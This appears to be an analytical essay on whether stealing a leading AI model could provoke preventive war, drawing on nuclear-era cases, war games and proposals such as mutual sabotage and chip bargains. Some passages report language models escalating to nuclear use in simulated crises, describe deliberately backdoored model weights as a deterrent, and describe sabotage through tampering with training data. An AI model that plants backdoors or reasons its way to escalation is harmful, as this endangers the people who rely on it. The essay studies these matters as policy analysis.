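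Many historians explain American restraint by the difficulty of a war. The United States had sent most of its troops home, had too few bombs and aircraft to hit all the Soviet targets, and did not know enough about the Soviet nuclear sites to strike only those. Others emphasise the immorality of an unprovoked attack that would probably have killed millions of civilians. Bas and Coe argue that the United States stayed so unprepared because it saw no hurry to rearm while the danger seemed years away. When it did rearm, in 1950, it reached the strength it wanted in two years, so it could have done the same from 1946.

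In the earlier example, the leader attacks once the rival's chance of success in the coming year is above 14%. Suppose American officials had put the Soviet chance at 2% a year through 1950, 10% in 1951 and 20% in 1952. Under that rule, they would have planned to attack at the start of 1952, more than two years after the Soviet test.

Bas and Coe admit that the evidence cannot show which explanation is right. A government would have stayed unprepared whether it thought war too expensive or thought it could wait. Michael Gordin, one of the historians they cite, considers the lack of preparation the most important reason there was no attack, though he adds that the long estimate also discouraged one.

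Soviet spying helped to shorten the wait for a Soviet bomb, and the Americans did not know by how much. If their estimates of that wait did hold them back from a preventive war, the hidden theft made such a war less likely, because they expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. The Soviet Union also delayed its test until it had material for more bombs, so that it would not reveal its success while still vulnerable. A state with a stolen AI model could likewise stay quiet until it had enough copies running.

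The American nuclear monopoly ended peacefully, but Soviet leaders, who had been careful not to provoke the United States into a war, became much bolder once they had nuclear weapons. In 1950 they approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South.

### Dimona and the Six-Day War

Between 5 and 10 June 1967, Israel fought Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq, and took territory from the first three. Historians usually trace the crisis to Arab–Israeli tensions and Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai. Some recent historians argue that Israel's nuclear programme at Dimona also played an important part.

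Israel and Egypt were both trying to build nuclear weapons. Getting them first would have helped Israel make up for its smaller army and lack of room to retreat, and Egypt for its weaker technology. Israel was much closer to success, and Egypt had long known about Israel's programme. Both sides could therefore expect the balance of power to shift strongly in Israel's favour, which gave Egypt a motive to attack while neither had a usable weapon.

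According to Shlomo Aronson, Israel took the Egyptian troops in the Sinai for the prelude to an attack on its nuclear programme and struck first. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez go further, claiming that the Soviet Union flew reconnaissance missions over Israel's nuclear sites and fed Egypt false reports of Israeli war preparations to worsen the crisis. Other historians dispute many of these claims. Bas and Coe do not take sides and say they are exploring the logic of one view.

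Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also supports part of the story. It reports that Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona during the crisis, possibly with Soviet help. But armies plan for many attacks that their governments never order, so the plans do not show that Dimona caused the war.

If the disputed reading is right, the state about to gain power started the war because it expected the declining state to attack first. A country close to a breakthrough in AI might also attack a rival that it expected to bomb its data centres, even if nobody had stolen anything.

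The period after Israel got the bomb was calmer. Israel did not seriously consider attacking Egypt to protect its nuclear monopoly. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year after the war and gave up its programme, which had little chance of success anyway because Egypt's finances were so poor. A state with a monopoly has less reason to attack when its rival is unlikely to catch up.

### Iraq in 2003

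American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by the weapons they believed it was hiding. The most serious shift in power they feared was an Iraqi nuclear bomb. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq did not have one and probably could not build one until 2007 to 2009, though it might need only several months to a year if it obtained enough nuclear material abroad. The State Department's analysts dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq was making a full-scale effort to build a bomb.

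Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Fuhrmann notes that some of its sites escaped the American bombing, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. United Nations inspectors later dismantled what they found, but left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

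Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 Iraq war to illustrate their model, in which a state sometimes attacks because it cannot rule out a hidden weapons programme. The American government also thought it had positive evidence, including aluminium tubes that some analysts believed were for centrifuges and reports, some based on forged documents, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. It had other motives too, such as removing Saddam Hussein, and the attacks of September 2001 had made it more afraid of unconventional weapons, so the nuclear estimate alone may not have been enough for war.

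Even so, Iraq is a warning about suspected thefts. Inspectors could visit factories, question scientists and test samples, but they still did not persuade the United States government, which was convinced Iraq was hiding something. A state accused of holding a stolen model would find it even harder to prove its innocence. But the United States expected a quick victory over a country without nuclear weapons, whereas a government with the same suspicions about a nuclear power would have to expect a far more destructive war.

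### The centrifuge designs that reached Pakistan

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He had access to centrifuge designs and helped translate some from German. His behaviour aroused suspicion, and in 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December, taking designs and information about suppliers.

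Pakistan used stolen centrifuge designs to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had the larger army, so a Pakistani bomb would cancel much of India's advantage. That bomb became more likely through the 1980s, and Pakistan could probably have built one by the second half of the decade. It first tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy Kahuta in a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, as did her son Rajiv Gandhi in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike, but India called it off at the last minute.

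It is reasonable to conclude that India considered attacking Pakistan's nuclear facilities, since a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1981 treated such an attack as a real possibility at the time. It is much less certain that India came within hours of carrying out a strike with Israel. The evidence for Israel's part comes mainly from journalists' accounts and the recollections of former officials, and neither government appears to have released records of a joint plan.

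India had several reasons not to raid Kahuta. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation, and that Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during the 1984 crisis. He thinks a raid would quite possibly have led to war.

The case differs from the theft of an AI model in two ways. First, Khan stole designs, which Pakistan needed about a decade to turn into a weapon, while a rival might put stolen weights to use within months. Second, the owner of the designs had little to fear from Pakistan. The country in danger was India, which had no control over Urenco's security. With an AI model, the victim of the theft would usually also be the state that lost power, so it would have both a reason to fight and a chance to prevent the theft.

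India had years of warning, a single well-known target and a strong motive, but did not attack. A leading state whose AI model had been stolen would have less time and worse targets. It might also fear a larger shift in power than India did, so India's restraint is only partly reassuring.

### How often governments have attacked

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which one country targeted nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no nuclear weapons. Most were part of larger wars. Allied commandos and aircraft attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, for instance, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. The handful that took place outside a war include two attacks Israel carried out without warning, against Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

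Neither Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor nor its raid on Syria's reactor started a war. The Osiraq attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Syria bulldozed the ruins of its reactor. Both countries had depended on one main site, and neither was close to having a bomb. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor. He thought the mission would be easy but declined because he expected an unannounced attack on another country to cause "severe blowback".

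Other governments considered attacks and decided against them. American officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and considered bombing North Korea's in 1994. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s. Fuhrmann finds that a history of violent conflict between two countries makes an attack more likely. All the countries without nuclear weapons that were attacked were non-democratic, although several democracies had nuclear programmes too. The leading state's response to the theft of an AI model would probably also depend on who stole it.

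Countries have also considered attacking the nuclear sites of states that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's during the border crisis of 1969. The only actual attack on a nuclear-armed country's nuclear sites in Fuhrmann's study came in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona site and missed. The study predates June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but those strikes would not count because Iran did not have nuclear weapons.

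Governments also respond to how close a programme seems to success. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, programmes that seemed within four years of success faced about a 6% chance of attack. If that is a yearly chance, a programme that seemed close for four years would face about a 22% risk. Intelligence estimates may be wrong, as they were about the Soviet bomb. The main estimate in 2002 was that Iraq needed five to seven years, so it would probably have counted as a more distant programme with a lower risk.

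These studies mostly concern nuclear programmes, but Lee examined ordinary economic growth. In each of his twelve pairs of great powers, the weaker state's economy changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger one's over about a decade. Ten of the twelve shifts ended in war. The next table divides them by whether the declining state planned to win quickly by manoeuvre or to wear its enemy down.

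| Declining state's military plan | Shifts | Declining state attacked | Rising state attacked | No war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick manoeuvre | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Every declining state that planned a quick victory attacked. When the declining state planned for attrition, peace was less common than Lee had predicted, because the rising state usually attacked instead. The theory of preventive war does not explain those four attacks, since a rising state should prefer to wait.

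The sample is also smaller than it looks, because its ten wars come from only four conflicts. Eight of the ten are pairs of countries that fought each other in the two world wars. Lee included a pair only if the declining state's planners already saw the other state as their main enemy in the region, which probably raises the share of pairs that ended in war.

These shifts were slow, so they support the view that gradual diffusion can be dangerous but cannot show whether a sudden theft would be worse. Lee stopped at 1945 because nuclear weapons may have changed the pattern. He identifies two later shifts between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1946 to 1961 and from 1970 to 1985, and neither ended in a war between them.

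### People and language models in simulated crises

Researchers also use games to study crises that have not happened yet. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American national security officials on a committee. They receive a scenario that is both an emergency and a sign of larger changes to come, and must recommend what the government should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency. A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players who saw an advantage in moving first urged a more aggressive response. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is more likely if leaders expect the first state with AGI to keep its advantage, but it is weak confirmation because the players may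 have known the same arguments.

Girven, who works at RAND, described the exercises as preparation for a crisis, not as predictions. RAND had by then run them 52 times across nine scenarios. They can show which options players overlook, what information players ask for first, and which beliefs divide them. Researchers cannot use them to estimate the odds of a war, because designers choose the crisis and players lose nothing if they choose badly. The players also advise one government instead of bargaining with another, so the exercises reveal little about whether the two governments could make a deal.

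The same limits apply to Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. A more direct test of the effect of theft would run the same crisis many times, with the rival stealing a model in half the games and catching up slowly in the others.

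Language models make it easier to run many war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

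In some games, one state was told that it was a rising power and the other that it was in decline. Payne found preventive reasoning in all of these games. In one, Claude played the declining power and wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further".

There were probably no more than six such games, because only nine had no deadline and at least three of those used a different scenario. Even if models reasoned this way in only 61% of games, they would do so in all six games about 5% of the time.

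The instructions also encouraged the result. They told the declining state that appearing weak would speed its decline, and the rising state that this was its moment to challenge the established order. In one game Claude, as the rising power, said it had to press its advantage because the scenario stated that the opportunity might not come again. In the bargaining model, however, a state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. The language models may therefore have been following their instructions, or repeating familiar ideas from books about international politics, without working out what they would lose from a future shift in power.

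The game's rules, as Payne describes them, do not make the rising state stronger over time, and military forces change only as fighting wears them down. On each turn, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, so a player that showed restraint was likely to lose territory even if a real government would have gained by avoiding war.

Preventive reasoning did not always lead to aggressive action. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the rising-and-declining games that it lost all three it played. But it used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it chose a limited nuclear strike, citing "certain strategic defeat" as the alternative.

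The games with deadlines are closer than those between rising and declining powers to Powell's model, in which a sudden shift comes at a known date. They suggest that a last chance to act can sharply change a player's behaviour. But the deadlines came with different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. None of his scenarios involved a stolen AI model.

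Language models also may not behave like human leaders. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which they were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and their behavior depended heavily on how researchers described the crisis. In his own games, the models had eight ways to make concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but never used any of them, so the games cannot show whether a better offer would have kept the peace.

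## Whether sabotage, trade limits or promises could take the place of war

A government that expects a stolen AI model to strengthen its rival can impose sanctions, disrupt the rival's computer networks, help the rival's enemies or offer a deal, instead of going to war or accepting the loss. The commitment problem gives it a reason to limit the shift in power, and war is only the most destructive way to do that. A less destructive measure can replace war if it prevents enough of the shift for long enough.

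### Weakening a rival without a war

In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) defines hassling as low-level military action that weakens another state. Schram finds that it can prevent a war, although officials and academics often worry that it could escalate by mistake. When a state's rise would leave no deal its rival could accept, a limited attack can make the rise small enough for a deal, and both states do better than they would in a war.

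In the earlier example, a theft raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, and the leader prefers war, worth 11.2, to peace, worth at most 9.36. Suppose sabotage prevents part of that rise. The table shows how much the leader could spend on the sabotage before war became the better choice, in units of one year's prize.

| Rival's chance next year after sabotage | Best peace, before the cost of sabotage | Most the leader would pay once | Most it would pay every year |
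|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.64 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 12.40 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 13.92 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

A single operation with a permanent effect could involve large losses and still be better than war, which would destroy 4 on the same scale. But sabotage is unlikely to reach every copy of a stolen file, so the leader would probably have to keep repeating it. For an endless campaign to be better than war, the losses from each operation would have to be small.

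Schram's three cases show the same difference. Israel's raid on Syria's reactor in 2007 was a single operation, and no war followed. The other two were long campaigns, by the United States in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and by Russia in Ukraine from 2014. Both ended in full invasions, though hassling may have postponed them. Russia's full invasion came after Schram's article was published.

Even a short delay can help, because a stolen model soon goes out of date. If the rival is eight months behind and needs two months to get its copy running, a cyberattack that delays it by another six months cancels the whole advantage of the theft. But the leader would have to get into the right networks. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks achieve little because China has already moved much of its computing power into an isolated zone.

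Low-cost sabotage can also create a risk of war where there would have been none. Suppose the theft would raise the rival's chance only to 0.5, too little for the leader to go to war over. Sabotage that lowered the chance to 0.4 would still be worth about 1.5 years' prizes to the leader. If it cost 0.2 of a year's prize, the leader would gain from it unless it carried a risk of about 10% or more of a nuclear war that left the leader with nothing. A government could easily underestimate that risk.

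Limited pressure may help a declining state judge its rival's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that mild containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Schram and Yoder likewise argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that limited conflict can help potential adversaries build trust. A hidden theft would undermine this, because the rival could cooperate in public while preparing to use the stolen model.

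### Chip controls and trade barriers

American export controls on chips work much like hassling, since a rival with fewer chips gets less power from a stolen model. Suppose a copy would raise the rival's chance of winning a war to 0.7 with plenty of chips but only to 0.5 with few. The controls then make a deal possible after a theft that would otherwise have led to war. They need to be in place early, because they do not remove the chips the rival already has.

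Export controls cost the leader sales and give the rival more reason to build its own chip industry. They can also make the rival desperate. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil supply that summer.

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a different way trade barriers can keep the peace. In their model, the rising state keeps a barrier that makes the market the two states are competing for less valuable, but does not slow the shift in power. If the declining state attacks, the barrier stays forever, so that state has less to win from a war and loses the prospect of freer trade. By "war" they mainly mean a trade war, though they say the model can also describe a military one.

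Suppose the barrier reduces the prize by a fifth, and the rival will remove it next year if there is no war. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 8.96 to the leader. Peace can be worth 0.8 + 8.36 = 9.16, so the leader waits. Together, the two states lose only a fifth of one year's prize. The rival must also prefer this peace to removing the barrier at once and fighting over the larger market, and in this example it does prefer it.

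Liu and Wen use the model to explain trade between the United States and China. They argue that trade barriers helped keep relations calm until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them made the 2018 trade war more likely. The timing fits the model poorly, because the model's declining state attacks before power shifts, but the United States waited about seventeen years while China grew. Liu and Wen also list other causes, such as the end of the Cold War and fading hopes that China would become a democracy, so the case cannot show how much the barriers mattered.

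A trade barrier that makes the rival's market less valuable would probably do little to prevent a war over a stolen model, because the leader would be fighting mainly to protect its own position.

### The threat of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains states that might race to build superintelligence. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

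In MAIM, any state may sabotage a rival's AI project that it considers too dangerous, either because the project might give the rival a monopoly on power or because the rival might lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that develop their successors without human help, which they think could make ten years of progress in one. A project becomes a target once any capable rival finds the risk unacceptable, rather than at a fixed limit.

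The attacks would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee to tamper with the training data. They could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

Proponents of deterrence through sabotage expect restraint because sabotage is much easier than defence. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim may not realise it has been attacked. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project before it is finished has little reason to race. To keep the attacks themselves limited,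 states would agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could spare those that serve ordinary customers.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the idea soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Another is that the threat may encourage a race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could stop them from attacking.

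The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against missile strikes but weaker against cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. But cyberattacks may not have a lasting effect. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. About fifteen years after its discovery, Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

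Another objection is that nobody would know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Each side would watch the other anxiously and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

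The threat of retaliation in kind might not prevent such attacks. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its opponent's better one, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen.

### Applying the threat to a thief

Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a model's weights, alongside covert sabotage, as a way to respond to a dangerous project under MAIM. They doubt that American companies can keep out another superpower's spies without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. They also advise each superpower against trying to be the only one with capable AI. If the leading country attacked another for stealing its model, it might therefore be defending the kind of monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

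A thief with a finished copy also has no training run to sabotage, and it can run the copy in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect. The threat of sabotage becomes somewhat stronger if the thief uses the copy to develop a much more powerful successor, since that would probably take many chips in one place and several months.

A theft gives the leader a clearer reason to act than gradual progress towards superintelligence does, because someone has either copied the file or not. But a copy is even harder to observe than a training project, so a policy of responding to every theft with sabotage would often fail or hit an innocent country.

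Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a form of sabotage that a thief would copy along with the model. A developer could announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, which might leave anyone who stole and used them open to attack. The announcement could even be a bluff. In the earlier example, the rival loses 0.1 by stealing the model and gains 0.304 from the copy, so it would give up the theft only if it thought the backdoor was more than 67% likely to make the copy worthless. An announcement alone would probably not be that convincing, but it might make the thief spend valuable time testing the copy.

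### Bargaining over chips

A deal might do more than sabotage if it limited the power the rival got from its copy. Bargains of this kind prevent war in Chadefaux's model, where each state's chance of winning depends on its share of military resources. The rising state can give up enough of these resources to remain too weak to demand much later, so the declining state does not have to trust its promises.

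States have bargained away military advantages to avoid war. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and India and Pakistan moved troops back from their border in 2002. But giving up an advantage does not always prevent war. Chadefaux also mentions that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it four days later.

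After a theft, the rival could give up some of its chips to make a deal possible. In the main example, it would have to limit the rise in its chance of winning to about 0.28 instead of 0.4. If the rise is proportional to the number of chips running the copy, the rival would have to give up about 30% of them. If the rise is proportional to the square root of that number, it would have to give up just over half. Peace would then be worth 8.8 to the rival, compared with 4.8 from war.

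These figures leave out income from civilian use of the chips. If that income were worth more than 4 to the rival, it would rather fight. The rival may also need the chips to defend itself against other countries, and its own companies would object to losing them.

The bargain would also do little to limit hacking, which needs few chips.

Inspectors could count the chips in a known data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location or stop working without regular permission. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI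 recognisable, such as special hardware or watermarks. However, a thief that wanted to hide its copy would have a strong reason to ignore these standards.

### How a state could show restraint

Patell and Guest compare several ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. The weakest involve sacrifices that it would make regardless of what it did later, either all at once or over time, because an aggressive government would make them too.

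Public promises are slightly better, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments might be too weak to do so.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the United States would recover by keeping its word. It could put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack both the host and its main target at once.

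The chips would have to be extremely valuable to deter the leader from breaking its promise. If domination would give the leader all of each year's prize instead of half, breaking the promise would be worth ten years' prizes. Chips may still be better collateral than money, because losing them would also weaken the AI that made domination possible.

The most convincing guarantee would be one that made domination impossible, such as weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Nobody yet knows how to reliably build such a guarantee into AI systems, or how to prove to an adversary that no secret system lacks it. For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy, rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and more power for Congress over first strikes.

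They consider only American promises, but a thief could also reassure its victim by using chips abroad, which the host government could cut off. Moonshot, for instance, relied on data centres abroad that host governments could have cut off in this way. The American rule that now restricts such arrangements leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips, but it may also mean that more of their computing power is inside China, where no outsider can switch it off.

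### Protection, threats and rewards

Mueller divides the ways to prevent attacks on AI development into three groups. A state can protect itself, or even attack first to weaken the other side. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure or reward a rival, so that peace looks better than attacking. The same approaches can be used to prevent theft, although each has a weakness.

A state has to spend on protection before an attack, and the attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Mueller adds that defences deter an attack only if the attacker loses something by trying. A rival loses little by trying to steal a model, so it may keep trying even if it usually fails. Threats of punishment are weaker because it is hard to prove who was responsible. They also have to be believable, and a threat of nuclear war over a stolen model would not be.

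According to Mueller, rewards work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. A leader in AI might sell its rival access to its best models and withdraw that access if the rival stole one. The rival would then have less to gain from stealing and more to lose. But it could use the same access for distillation, so the leader would give away some of the ability it was trying to protect.

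A country cannot protect itself as fully as possible and also stay vulnerable in order to reassure its rivals. Mueller therefore favours measures that make a country safer without threatening anyone, such as keeping spare capacity and getting better at identifying attackers.

Mazarr proposes a similar approach as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so each side would also keep up in AI, watch the other's progress closely, and prepare its networks and society to withstand attacks. He argues mainly that AI's advantages will arrive slowly and unevenly, so neither side should face a sudden choice between war and defeat.

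A sudden event such as the theft of an AI model could test this argument. The argument would hold if the thief needed years to turn the copy into military power. But if the copy gave the thief dangerous abilities within weeks, the leader might decide that its promise did not cover the theft.

Preparing for attacks would help either way. If stronger networks reduced the rise in the rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to less than 0.28, the leader would no longer have to choose war. The leader could strengthen its networks without proving a theft or getting the rival's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience and new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to slow AI down or win the race.

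### Settling a theft that nobody admits

A direct settlement would be difficult because the thief would deny having the model, and it could hardly negotiate over the use of a copy it claimed did not exist. The leader might not want to present its evidence, since that could reveal how its spies had found out about the theft. Paying the thief not to use the copy would encourage further thefts.

The rival also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. The two governments might have more success with a general agreement on chips that didn't mention the theft. The rival could accept limits without admitting to the theft, and the leader could verify at least part of the rival's compliance.

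Such an agreement might not have to last long. In the main example, if the copy would be out of date in eight months, the rival would gain about a fifth of one year's prize by using it to demand better terms, compared with more than six years' prizes if the advantage were permanent. A modest penalty could therefore keep the rival to a short agreement. It would not be enough if the rival could use those eight months to win a war, or if it expected to steal the next model too.
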